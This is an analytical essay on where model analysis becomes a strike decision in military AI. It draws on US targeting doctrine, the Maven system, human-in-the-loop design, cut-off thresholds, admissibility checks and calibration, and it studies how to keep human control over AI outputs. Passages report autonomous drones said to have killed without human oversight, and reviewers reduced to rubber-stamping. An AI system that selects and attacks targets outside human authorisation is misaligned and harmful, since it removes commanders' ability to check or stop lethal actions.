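# The decision boundary in military AI: where model analysis becomes an operational decision

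## The path from sensor data to a strike, and the meaning of the decision boundary

In military AI, the decision boundary is the point in a workflow at which analysis becomes a decision to act. Armed forces now use software to find possible targets, describe them, rank them and suggest weapons to use against them, while a human officer still carries responsibility for the order to strike. Somewhere between the first sensor image and the explosion, a judgement about what an object probably is turns into an instruction to destroy it. Where that happens is harder to say than one might expect. (Machine-learning engineers use the same phrase for the line between two classes in a classifier, which is a different subject.)

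The best-known software of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the US government owns and Palantir develops. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reported that an agreement of 1 October opened it to every command in the Marine Corps, including the reserves, and that about 5,500 marines had used it in a single month that summer. Terrill also cites Pentagon officials who say that US forces relied on it to find and strike more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran in 2026.

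### From an image to an order

Suppose a satellite image shows a long vehicle beside a shed, and an analyst suspects it is a missile launcher. The vehicle may already count as a "target", even though nobody has decided anything yet. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* uses that word for any entity or object that planners consider for possible engagement. It also classes targeting as a command function, so a commander must oversee it and cannot leave it to the intelligence staff.

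The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the fullest public account of the American procedure, divides the targeting cycle into six phases that can overlap and repeat. In phase 1 the commander sets objectives and priorities, and names anyone else who may validate targets or approve the target list.

Most of the paperwork falls in phase 2, target development. The analyst nominates the vehicle for development and opens an electronic folder for the intelligence, planning and legal information about it. Once the folder meets the command's standards, the vehicle goes on a list of candidates. The commander may then ask the intelligence agencies to vet it, a step the Joint Chiefs advise reserving for objects that analysts could easily mischaracterise or that may have both civilian and military uses. The agencies' answers clarify the risk but do not bind the commander. To validate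 the candidate, a board or similar body then checks it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when troops may use force). A validated target goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are conditions on striking it. A separate no-strike list holds protected places such as hospitals and schools. Finally, the air, land or naval component nominates the target again, this time for a prioritised list that covers a set period.

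In phase 3, specialists work out which weapon, and how much of it, would produce the desired effect, which the military calls weaponeering. They also estimate collateral damage, the harm that a strike would probably do to civilians and their property. Where civilian lives or property are at risk, the Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow the decision to authorise a strike to rest solely on "a mechanistic or numeric process". In phase 4, the commander approves, rejects or amends the prioritised list, and the staff then send tasking orders to the units. The units plan and carry out the mission in phase 5. The damage is assessed in phase 6, which may lead to a recommendation to strike again.

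The military calls this route, used for planned targets, deliberate targeting. But suppose the launcher drives off the night before the strike, and a drone later films a similar shape under trees some distance away. It is now a target of opportunity, and the staff switch to dynamic targeting, a sequence of six steps inside phase 5: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Finding means detecting something worth a closer look. The staff may then match it to a planned target, pursue it at once, hand it back to the slower process, keep watching, or discard it. Fixing means confirming what it is and exactly where it is, and tracking means keeping it in view. The fourth step, confusingly named "target", includes nearly everything that phases 2 to 4 spread across several lists and boards: validation, restrictions, choice of weapon, collateral damage estimate and approval.

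| Point on the path | Planned target | Target of opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Image and detection | Phase 2: an analyst notices a possible target | Find |
| Identification | Phase 2: the folder grows | Fix, then track |
| Nomination | Phase 2: once for development, again for the prioritised list | Target: staff put forward an option for attack |
| Review | Phase 2 validation; phase 3 weaponeering and damage estimate | Target: the same kinds of check, in less time |
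| Approval | Phase 4: the commander approves the list | Target: an officer approves this engagement under the commander's guidance |
| Strike | Phase 5 | Engage |
| Assessment | Phase 6 | Assess, then phase 6 |

The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general diligence on both routes, but they accept that a target of opportunity may be struck with less information on file. They also accept that in the extreme case, where a single aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, finding and fixing the target can happen almost together, followed by a much shorter round of coordination and approval.

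### What the software does along the way

Project Maven started at the "find" end of this path. The Pentagon began it in 2017 to sort drone footage with computer vision and pick out possible militant hideouts (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The present system covers much more of the path.

Maven's first function is data fusion, which puts radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and written reports on one map, the "common operating picture". Staff previously had to use a different program for each kind of data. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, spoke in March of eight or nine such systems. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that in September the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" of them. For the launcher, the satellite image, a radio intercept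 from the same grid square and an old report about the shed can now appear side by side.

Detection relies on vision models, which learn from many labelled images to recognise vehicles, weapons or changes in a building. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes another Palantir product, MetaConstellation, in which vision models follow objects in imagery, language-processing models search text feeds for names, places and intentions, and users can write rules that trigger an alert. An analyst could presumably set an alert for whenever a long vehicle leaves that shed.

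According to Klare, commanders can then have Maven list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Maven also identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike and proposes a line of attack and munitions. After the strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, which starts the next cycle. Stanley described going from identifying a target to a course of action to "actioning that target, all from one system". He was speaking at Palantir's conference, and nearly everything public about Maven's performance comes from officials or the company, so the public accounts are better evidence of what the system is for than of how well it works.

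Public accounts disagree about the role of language models. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says that Anthropic's model Claude scans and summarises relevant documents, while Maven itself suggests targets and helps staff set priorities. Klare says that Claude and Maven together generate and rank the target lists. In June, C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) covered a court statement in which Stanley credited Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company, with helping US forces deliver over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in four days. He made the statement to support a government motion to dismiss a lawsuit against a power plant that supplies Grok's data centres, so the government had a reason to make the model sound important. "Helping" could also mean anything from summarising reports to choosing bombs.

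This vagueness matters for the boundary, and it is why Wood and colleagues want people to name the component instead of saying "AI". A vision model can mistake a timber lorry for a launcher. A language model can leave out the one sentence in a report saying that the shed belongs to a farm. An officer would catch the first error by looking at the picture again, but would have to read the original report to catch the second.

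How much AI is used on the path also depends on the kind of target. Albergotti, in an article about the strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab, reported that the military used AI mostly for unknown or moving targets. Fixed sites came from lists that analysts had compiled over decades, and human reviewers would normally recheck them in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. On that account, people would have done most of the work of identifying the launcher beside its shed as a target, while software would have played a larger part in identifying the launcher under the trees.

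### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that analyses data or recommends options to a person but does not carry out the action. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human input. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguishes the two by where they are used in the targeting cycle. Autonomous weapons work only in the execution phase, where they apply a general decision that people made in advance, such as to attack any radar of a certain type. Decision-support software can be used in every phase. It may describe a situation, predict what an enemy will do or recommend an action, and some systems do only one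 of these.

If an autonomous weapon classifies a civilian vehicle as a launcher, it attacks the vehicle unless something intervenes. The same mistake by Maven, a decision-support system, leads to an attack only if a person believes it and acts on it. Decision support is safer only because of this human step, so its safety depends heavily on whether the person is able to doubt the system's classification.

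Militaries used decision support software long before machine learning. A program that computes an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, for example, gives the same answer to the same input every time. Systems that learn from data are harder to check, because the steps from input to output are often obscure. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) warn that the word "support" suggests the software strengthens human judgement, when in many cases the software seems to weaken it. They keep the term only because it is widely used.

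A human "in the loop" has to act before the system can go on, so no missile leaves the launcher if they do nothing. A human "on the loop" watches a system that will launch the missile unless they stop it. The American Patriot air-defence system can work either way with the same hardware. Blanchard and Bruun point out that in manual mode the operator performs the engagement, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages the selected target independently of the operator, who is then on the loop at best. They conclude that the line between decision support and an autonomous weapon depends on configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements as much as on the machine.

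If a headquarters sends every target its software recommends to the strike cell after ten minutes unless an officer objects, the software still cannot fire a weapon and would still count as decision support under most definitions. But a single line in the standing orders has moved the officer from approving each target (in the loop) to being able to veto it (on the loop).

### Two places to look for the decision

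The current formulation of the decision boundary comes from *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, March 2026), a paper prompted by the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on military uses of Claude. It describes a workflow in which the move from analysis to action happens only after a review that the state controls, never inside a model that a supplier governs. The argument is conceptual, with no experiment or field trial behind it, but its criticism of the phrase "human in the loop" doesn't depend on one. Wei and Shu find the phrase inadequate because a person can be in the loop when somebody else has already determined the options on the screen. They have the supplier in mind, but an analyst, a ranking formula or an old database can also determine those options.

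The formal boundary, where the rules assign the decision to a person, can differ from the effective boundary, where the outcome is settled in practice.

The formal boundary is fairly easy to find in American doctrine. It lies in phase 4 for a planned target, when the commander approves the prioritised list, and in the "target" step for a target of opportunity, when that one engagement is approved. After approval, a planned target still goes through find, fix, track and the remaining steps. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that these steps simply confirm and verify earlier decisions, though they sometimes lead to a change or a cancellation.

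The effective boundary can lie well before that. The draft list in phase 4 often holds more targets than the force can strike, so planners draw a cut line where they expect resources to run out. The line is an estimate, and urgent targets can upset it, but a target just above it will probably be hit and one just below it probably will not. If software supplies the ranking, a small change in a score can move the launcher across the line, and the commander who signs the whole list may never consider the launcher individually. Blanchard and Bruun observe that a prioritisation tool also influences which potential targets its users see, and users cannot reconsider a target they were never shown. They also describe how a person who relies too heavily on the system can become a "passive approver" of its recommendations.

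A person can also make the early decision. If an analyst put the shed on a list years ago and every later reviewer works from that analyst's file, the decision was more or less made when the analyst closed the file. The effective boundary can also come later than the formal one. Crews and controllers keep checking a target's identity up to and during the attack, and a pilot who sees a school bus beside the launcher and turns away has made the effective decision.

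Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval could become "a mere formality", which would widen the gap between the two boundaries. The headline figures from Iran cannot show whether this has happened. Two thousand targets in 96 hours averages about one every three minutes, but that doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a target, because many reviewers can work in parallel and planners may have finished the files on a large share of those targets long before the war. Locating the effective boundary would require knowing how often reviewers refused or changed a recommendation, and whether they had any information that the system had not given them. Even a low rate of refusal would be ambiguous, since either good recommendations or inattentive reviewers could produce it.

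## Where the handover from analysis to action can be placed

If a state wants someone it has authorised to make the real decision, rather than have it settled earlier in a ranking formula or an analyst's old file, it has to build the workflow to ensure this. Wei and Shu propose a design for such a workflow.

### Wei and Shu's layers and steps

Wei and Shu divide a command-support system into six layers. An input layer takes in data and records where each item came from, how reliable the source is and how uncertain the content is. In an analytical layer, one or more models produce summaries, warnings and options. The state controls an orchestration layer, which routes tasks to models, picks a substitute if one fails, applies confidence thresholds and puts every model's output into a common format. A constraint and review layer holds the state's own restrictions and its rules on when people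 must review an output. An authorisation layer blocks any consequential action that rests on model output alone. An audit layer logs the model, its version, the prompts, the rules that fired, what people did and what happened, so that the state can investigate or return to an earlier version.

Work passes through these layers in seven steps. For the long vehicle beside the shed, they might look like this:

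1. The satellite image enters through a controlled interface, with a tag giving its source.
2. A vision model returns a structured finding, such as "probable missile launcher" with a position and a score. It may not return a command.
3. The state's orchestration software evaluates the score, the context and any restrictions, and uses a fallback if it needs one.
4. Constraint checks establish whether the finding may go any further, for example whether the image is recent enough.
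5. Human reviewers examine the finding at checkpoints that policy has set in advance.
6. An authorised person or office converts the reviewed finding into an operational decision.
7. Logs of the whole sequence support audit, investigation, rollback and learning.

The decision boundary falls between steps 5 and 6. Wei and Shu do not think a person at step 5 is enough, so they ask for four properties in the system's design. Contestability means authorised staff can reject or override an output without breaking the workflow. If rejecting one label froze every other file in the queue, staff would soon stop rejecting labels. Traceability means staff can see which model, version, data and rules shaped the output. An escalation structure automatically sends ambiguous or high-consequence cases to a higher level. Non-self-execution means no model output can directly trigger a strike or another coercive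 act.

Non-self-execution is probably the easiest of these to verify, because an engineer can check whether any path runs from the model to the weapon. But it guarantees rather little, since a system still meets the condition if an officer clicks "approve" on every item.

A larger gap is that contestability and traceability apply only to outputs that reach somebody. Wei and Shu worry about suppressed outputs, but mainly as a danger of depending on a supplier. Their own orchestration layer has confidence thresholds too, and a launcher that falls below either the state's threshold or the supplier's never reaches the reviewer. The log of rules that fired might record an object that the state's software stopped, but it would not record one that the model had already dropped.

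Because their argument is conceptual, Wei and Shu leave to future work even the measures needed to test the design, such as how well the system copes when the state swaps one model for another. They also leave open how it would perform with poor communications or against enemy deception, both of which are likely in war. They have published only the public version of their method, the Energetic Paradigm, and withhold its inner workings as trade secrets, so outsiders cannot check it. Shu is affiliated with the Institute of Energetic Paradigm, which gives him an interest in the method's success. None of this makes the sequence wrong, and readers can still judge its logic for themselves.

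Wei and Shu never say where the checkpoints should go, which makes their sequence harder to apply. The sequence rules out a handover inside the model and best fits one at the strike order. But a state could follow all seven steps and still treat the decision as made at nomination or validation, or leave the real decision to the pilot.

### Five placements, and one lorry

The handover happens at the stage where a person or system turns a finding into a commitment to strike. Later stages carry out that commitment unless someone stops them. The choice of stage therefore determines how much a person can still change.

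| Placement | What a person can still change | What is already fixed | What an error costs to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the model | Nothing about this target; only settings such as area and threshold, before use | Identification and selection, and in an armed system the attack | Nothing can undo an attack; a missed object is cheap to recover if anyone suspects it exists |
| Target nomination | Whether to open a file, and what further images to request | Where the sensors looked and what the model left out | Some hours of an analyst's time |
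| Target validation | Whether to allow the target, and under what restrictions | The pool of candidates and, usually, the description in the file | Staff work, plus corrections to every list that carries the target |
| Strike order | Whether, when and with what to strike | The description, and usually the shortlist and ranking | A recall message, a diverted aircraft, perhaps a lost opportunity |
| Weapon release | Whether to fire now, and sometimes the aim point | Nearly all the reasoning that led to this target | A wasted sortie before release; lives afterwards |

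Suppose the long vehicle is really a timber lorry. A vision model has scored 3,000 vehicles in one morning's images and passes on the 40 that score 0.80 or more, including the lorry at 0.83. A real launcher stands under camouflage netting 11 kilometres away. The netting lowers its score to 0.74, so it never appears on anyone's screen.

If the model sits in an armed drone that may attack anything above the cut-off, the drone destroys the lorry before anyone has looked at it. People could have prevented this only earlier, when they chose the cut-off, the search area and the hours of operation. Armed forces may already have placed the handover here. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a report, which it treats as unconfirmed, that Ukrainian forces tested drones near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 and that these killed Russian soldiers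 without human oversight while in "Terminator mode". In Britain, policy since 2022 has promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in selecting and engaging targets. *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026) quotes a Financial Times article by Charles Clover, who reports that some officials now want to make that involvement optional. The armed forces minister, Al Carns, indicated to Clover that machines might make targeting decisions in exceptional circumstances.

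With decision-support software, a person at least looks at the lorry, but nobody looks at the launcher. Someone could easily recover it by lowering the cut-off to 0.70 and running the model again, but first they would have to suspect that they had missed something. People cannot look through all the images themselves, either. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Random spot checks would be unlikely to find so rare an object, since analysts who looked at 50 of the 2,960 rejected vehicles would have less than a 2% chance of including the launcher. They would do better to look at the vehicles just under the cut-off.

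At nomination, the analyst sees the lorry in a yellow box, which is how Maven marks a detection. According to Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of how an American army corps developed the system, the software highlights images and intelligence analysts review them. The analyst can delete the label, compare last week's picture or ask for a radar pass. A mistake at this stage is still only an entry in a folder. Such errors do get caught. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf cites an Associated Press investigation of Israeli translation software that confused an Arabic word for "payment" with "payload". People were put on a target list as a result before someone noticed the error.

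By the time a lorry mislabelled as a missile launcher reaches validation, it has a full file. The board asks whether a missile launcher at that spot would be a lawful target and whether striking it would serve the commander's aims, and it correctly answers yes. It may add a restriction, such as forbidding a strike while farm workers are nearby, or send the file back for more evidence. But if the board assumes the label is right, it can do its job carefully and still approve the lorry as a target. Reversing that approval takes more work than deleting a label, because other staff have started to plan around it.

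The commander who gives the strike order chooses the time and the weapon, and can refuse. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, says in a clip broadcast by Democracy Now! that people will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, which places the formal handover at the strike order or later. In the public demonstrations that CSIS describes, a Maven user selects a detected target, compares the available strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel, and then orders the strike on the same screen. An algorithm can propose and rank the assets, but every option is a way of hitting the target. The commander has to think of waiting until morning, or of sending someone to look at the shed, unless a designer has included those options.

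The single screen also affects the choice of where to place the handover. Moving detections between the older systems by hand was slow, but each transfer showed the target to somebody who might question it. Probasco found that in exercises the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the best-known targeting cell of the Iraq war with about 20 people, where the earlier cell had used more than 2,000. The comparison measures efficiency and doesn't include error rates. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but it gives no error figures either. CSIS may be right, but a cell with a hundredth of the staff has far fewer people who might notice a misidentified target, such as the "launcher" with logs on it.

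At weapon release, the pilot has the most recent view of the target and may well see that it is logs, not a launcher. Holding fire then wastes one flight. But the pilot cannot attack the real launcher, because nobody knows it is there, so even a perfect final check corrects only one of the model's two errors. A later handover gives the person deciding more recent information about the selected target but fewer alternatives to it.

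### Where people remain in the Airwars and AI Now chain

In late July 2026, Airwars, a non-profit that studies civilian harm in war, and the AI Now Institute, an American research group, released an interactive account of where people take part in such a chain. The account, *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, follows a fictional attack through six stages: sensors and data, surveillance, intelligence and identification, selection, strike, and assessment afterwards. Airwars and AI Now say advanced militaries already use the kinds of AI it shows, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

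The story begins with algorithms that scan satellite images for changes. They have flagged twelve sites in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. Software tracks every phone that enters the area. When a new phone appears, an analyst starts to watch it, which is the first choice a person makes about an individual in the story.

The phone sends a text in a dialect that the analyst does not speak. The duty translator is unavailable, so the analyst relies on the machine translation. The words "launching soon" in the translation set off an emergency protocol. The system matches the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo and rates his likelihood of belonging to the opposing army at seven out of ten, the score at which it classifies someone as a member.

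The analyst must review the evidence for this rating within three minutes. It includes social media posts, again in machine translation. About 30% of Christo's Facebook connections belong to the opposing army, he has made six calls to its members in two weeks, and cameras have placed him near one of its bases three times. The analyst skips the rest of the evidence and confirms the rating. Command signs off quickly and sends a surveillance drone. Software uses size and gait to label four people loading crates as military-aged males. The analyst concludes that the cargo is probably connected with recent attacks, and an urgent recommendation to strike follows before the trucks can leave.

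People watch the phone, confirm the rating, approve the drone and interpret its pictures. Until the drone arrives, however, software has already translated, matched or scored everything they have to go on. When the trucks are loading, no one has yet formally decided to strike. But whoever chose seven as the threshold arguably made the effective decision, at least about who Christo is, because the system would not have classified him as a member if the threshold had been eight.

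In news coverage of the project, the headline of Antipov (2026), in *Человек в контуре — только на бумаге* ("Human in the loop, but only on paper"), has AI running four of the six stages of a military strike. The article itself says the project quotes a recent book on American military AI, according to which people in some operations took a direct part in two of six stages, partly supervised another, and left the rest to automation. The headline therefore counts the partly supervised stage as run by AI and omits the qualifier "some operations". Antipov also doesn't name the two stages in which people took a direct part, so readers can't infer much from the count about where the handover was. Direct human involvement in validation and the strike order would be a very different arrangement from direct involvement in data collection and damage assessment.

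Antipov also reports that the project's creators chose fiction because real military platforms are secret. Their story is good evidence of how a human step can become a formality, but it can't show how often this happens. Khlaaf, who co-wrote the project, goes further in her Democracy Now! interview, calling the separation between decision support and autonomous weapons "pretty superficial in practice" because people under pressure approve whatever the machine recommends. That fits the analyst with three minutes, but not her own example of the mistranslated payment, where somebody caught the error even though the system was fallible and lives were at stake.

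### Late override, or judgement throughout

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, shares the doubts about rushed reviewers and concludes that militaries should rely on them less. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he calls late human override the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's errors, especially in combat, where people usually think a human matters most.

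Santoro gives the example of a white van that comes into view when intelligence has linked a threat to a white van but little else is known. The van may carry explosives or something harmless. He disputes the usual view that only a person on the spot can interpret its movements, timing and surroundings. If those cues are systematic enough to guide a person, he argues, engineers could in principle build them into a model, and if they are not, the person is relying on intuition under stress and fatigue. He also answers the objection that every battle is new, arguing that a tired operator with seconds to decide is unlikely to cope with a situation too unfamiliar for a model with extensive training data.

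No system can eliminate both the risk of missing a real threat and the risk of striking an innocent vehicle, and reducing one tends to increase the other. Santoro wants the institution to set the balance beforehand, in line with its doctrine and rules of engagement, so that it doesn't depend on who is on shift.

The cut-off that minimises expected harm depends on how bad a wrongful strike is compared with a missed threat. Let p be the probability that the vehicle is a real threat, M the harm from missing a real threat, and H the harm from striking an innocent vehicle. Striking has the lower expected harm when (1 − p) × H is less than p × M, which is the same as p > H / (H + M). If a wrongful strike counts as four times as bad as a missed threat, the cut-off is 4/5, or 0.80. Anyone who sets an armed drone's cut-off at 0.80 and treats its scores as probabilities has made that moral judgement,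 even if they didn't realise it.

By the same formula, the right cut-off depends on where the handover is placed. When an analyst is going to examine every detection, a false alarm takes up only a few minutes of work, so H is tiny and the cut-off should be low. A setting of 0.80 might suit the armed drone, but it is much too high for software that only feeds analysts, and it is why the software dropped the launcher under the netting. In practice, a very low cut-off would produce more detections than the analysts could examine, so a shortage of staff means it has to be raised somewhat. Santoro is right that no override at the end of the process can repair a badly chosen setting at the start, because the person at the end never sees what the setting removed.

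Santoro wants to keep human operators in the field. They would monitor the system as a whole for odd outputs or patterns of engagement its designers didn't expect, and step in when it is failing. He believes this is compatible with the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't specify where people should exercise it.

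The essay ranks safeguards by reasoning, without measurements. Santoro's argument against an override depends on the operator being under extreme time pressure "with no more information than the system itself possesses". The analyst reviewing Christo's file is in that position, but a pilot who can see logs on a trailer has information the system lacks. Santoro's answer about novelty is also weaker than it looks, because a person who cannot make sense of a situation can hold fire, whereas a classifier may return a high score for an object unlike anything in its training data. Engineers can program a system to abstain when its uncertainty is high, but this works only if the system detects that uncertainty. Holding fire is also dangerous if the van is driving towards a checkpoint full of soldiers.

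Monitoring can come too late for the people hit by the early strikes. If the share of wrong targets doubled from 15% to 30%, 40 strikes would produce about twelve mistakes instead of six. A monitor who judges by results would need to see many of those strikes before they could distinguish the change from bad luck.

*Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025), from a research project at the University of Southern Denmark, also places human judgement throughout a system's life, but keeps a person in charge at the end. It draws on surveys and interviews from a group of 47 legal, military, technical and other experts. It describes nine stages at which people make decisions: the period before development, research and development, procurement, testing, training and human-system integration, political and strategic considerations, operational command, tactical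 use, and review, reuse or retirement. Developers can build an interface that separates human tasks from machine tasks and shows users when the system is not working as planned. Buyers and testers can identify the system's limits before anyone depends on it, and the military can revise or withdraw it after use. Nadibaidze also warns against reducing the human role to "a veto or nominal approval".

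Nadibaidze's definition of human agency requires a person to understand a system and reasonably foresee its effects, to deliberate and decide in time, and to be able to change how the system is used. It is hard to find one person in the lorry example who meets all these conditions. The engineer who set the cut-off understands the model but could not have foreseen this lorry. The pilot can act, but has little time and probably no idea why the model scored the vehicle 0.83. This is a good argument for putting judgement at several stages, though the map records experts' recommendations without testing whether they reduce errors.

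Early choices also cannot settle how much harm a particular strike would do. In the formula, H depends on who is near the vehicle at that moment. Suppose the designers assumed an empty farm and set H at four times M. After the commander signs the order, a school bus stops beside the lorry, and H rises to perhaps fifty times M. The cut-off should now be 50/51, or about 0.98, so a score of 0.83 is no longer high enough, although nothing about the lorry has changed. A better cut-off chosen months earlier might have helped the software find the launcher under the netting, but it would not have protected the bus. Designers could have the software estimate who is nearby and adjust the cut-off itself, but that estimate can also be wrong or out of date, so somebody must be able to question it. American doctrine already forbids a purely numeric process from authorising a strike that puts civilians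 at risk.

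## Checks on whether a model's output may be considered at all

An admissibility check is a set of tests that software can run on a model's output without human judgement. For a vehicle with a score of 0.83, the software can check when a satellite took the picture, whether the position lies inside a hospital compound, and whether anyone approved the model for this kind of target. An output that fails goes no further. Wei and Shu's workflow places the check just before human review, so reviewers do not spend their few minutes on a finding based on an outdated image.

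Wei and Shu do not list the conditions. An American military instruction gives some of them, and in 2026 researchers in other fields published several general designs. Any tests of these designs used money transfers, computer networks and insurance appeals, so the results do not show how a check would perform in military use.

### From the model's record to a verdict

A yellow box and a number don't provide enough information to test. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for judging the advice that language models give to operators of industrial plants. It specifies a record with eight parts: the proposed action, the diagnosis behind it, the evidence with its sources, the checks the system has already run, the authority the system works under, its confidence, the ways to reverse the action, and information for auditors. For the long vehicle beside the shed, the action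 might be "nominate for target development" and the diagnosis "probable missile launcher". The evidence would be one satellite image, with its time and sensor, and a radio intercept from the same grid square. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, similarly requires every recommendation to include a justification that the commander can trace to its data sources.

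With the record in hand, the check could run like this:

1. Software confirms that the record is complete and readable.
2. It looks up which conditions apply to the proposed action. Sending a drone for a second look needs fewer than nominating a target.
3. It tests each condition against the evidence.
4. It combines the results into one verdict and attaches the reason.
5. It passes the output to a human reviewer, blocks it, or sends it back with a request for something specific.

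Step 3 needs more results than "pass" and "fail". *Secure Formal Raising* (2026), a proposal for protecting the development of AI systems, gives every piece of evidence two yes-or-no values, one for support and one for counter-evidence. Of the four combinations, support alone is a pass, counter-evidence alone is a refutation, both together are a conflict, and neither means that evidence is missing. A program that checked only for support would treat a conflict as a pass. A fifth result covers evidence that has gone out of date.

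| Result | Example for the vehicle | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | The image is 40 minutes old | Test the remaining conditions; if all hold, send to human review |
| Refuted | The position is inside a hospital compound | Block, and keep the counter-example |
| Missing | The image has no time stamp | Block for now, and request the time or a new image |
| Expired | The image is five months old | Block for now, and request a new image |
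| Conflicting | A radar pass shows no vehicle | Block for now, and have someone resolve the conflict |

The "missing" row is easy to get wrong. *EPOCH* (2026), a design for automated discovery, treats a check that could not run because of an equipment fault as unresolved, since the fault is not evidence of whether the proposal is correct. *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) adds that an empty or prematurely ended list of checks is not evidence of a pass. A program that reports "no failures found" will also report it when it has tested nothing.

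### The conditions

Provenance means which sensor or person produced a piece of data and whether anyone has altered it since. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) describes a test that replayed evidence from three successful computer-network tasks, with faults planted in some of it. In 27 cases the evidence looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, had replaced the true record, or dated from before a network fault. A program that judged only the content accepted all 27. A fixed rule on origin and age rejected all 27 and accepted the nine clean cases, and adding a separate verifier changed none of these results. The difference is large, but it comes from only three tasks with planted faults.

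Provenance also matters legally in targeting. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires commanders to do what is feasible to verify a target. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) argues that tools for authenticating images and intercepts change what is feasible. A commander who could have found out that an intercept was synthetic would presumably find it harder to justify not checking.

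*Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) describes software that confirms that the records a model relies on came from its logged search. The software does not check whether those records are relevant, so a genuine report about a launcher at a different farm would pass. The model has to judge relevance itself, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

American forces have had a rule on the age of data for years. Under the Joint Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), commands should ensure before a strike that the imagery used for a collateral damage estimate is at most 90 days old. *TRW* (2026), a design whose examples include sending out rescue boats, sets a limit of 1,800 seconds (30 minutes) for an observation used to support an irreversible action. Both limits may be reasonable. A hospital's location seldom changes within 90 days, but a launcher can leave its shed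 in minutes, so a 90-day limit would be useless for checking whether the launcher is still there.

How current a record is depends on when someone last observed the site. *ZeroGate* (2026) points out that an unchanged old record cannot establish that the facts are current. A database entry may have stayed the same since March because nothing has happened at the site or because nobody has looked.

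Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when the sources are independent. If two sources are each wrong one time in ten and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about one time in a hundred. If one copied the other, both will be wrong one time in ten, although the screen still shows two reports. Software can detect the copying only if each report names its own sources. The checker's independence also matters. *Not All Evidence Is Admissible* (2026) describes a design for medical AI in which the checker is not shown the diagnosis that the other model favours, so it cannot select evidence to fit. The checker compares the items of evidence with the original input and with one another, but two copies of the same mistaken report would still appear to corroborate each other.

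The protected-site test compares the target's position with the no-strike list. Under Joint Staff rules, staff must check every lawful target of opportunity against the list. The rules also let a command list a site before verifying it, and they require staff to assume that a building such as a clinic on a military base serves its protected function until someone confirms otherwise.

Permitted use is a check on the model itself. Misra and colleagues distinguish three levels of authority. At the lowest level, a model may explain and recommend checks. At the middle level, it may propose limited corrective actions for human approval, and at the highest, it may propose actions within a fixed operating range. Poor evidence can lower the level, but the model's claim that it needs more authority can never raise it. A model cleared only to summarise reports would therefore fail this check if it nominated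 a target. *TRW* also requires that the model be the current version before a high-consequence action.

A full test would also cover the model's training, but the paperwork for that may not exist. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applied American procurement rules to a scenario in which a programme buys a targeting model, and found that the rules only partly cover the origin and labelling of training data.

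### What a stated confidence is worth

Stated confidence is the condition most easily misread. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 83 of every 100 vehicles it scores at 0.83 are launchers. An uncalibrated model may still rank likelier launchers above less likely ones, but a cut-off of 0.80 then doesn't show how likely a vehicle that passes is to be a launcher. Only half of the vehicles that pass might be launchers.

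A model calibrated in one setting can also be miscalibrated in another. Suppose engineers calibrated the vision model on test images in which half the long vehicles were launchers, but only one in a hundred is a launcher in the area it now searches. In the test, a score of 0.83 meant that such an image was about 4.9 times as likely to come from a launcher as from something else (0.83 divided by 0.17). In the new area, the odds before looking at the image are 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 4.9 gives roughly 1 to 20. If launchers and lorries look the same as they did in the test, the screen still shows 0.83 for such an image, but the true probability is about 5%.

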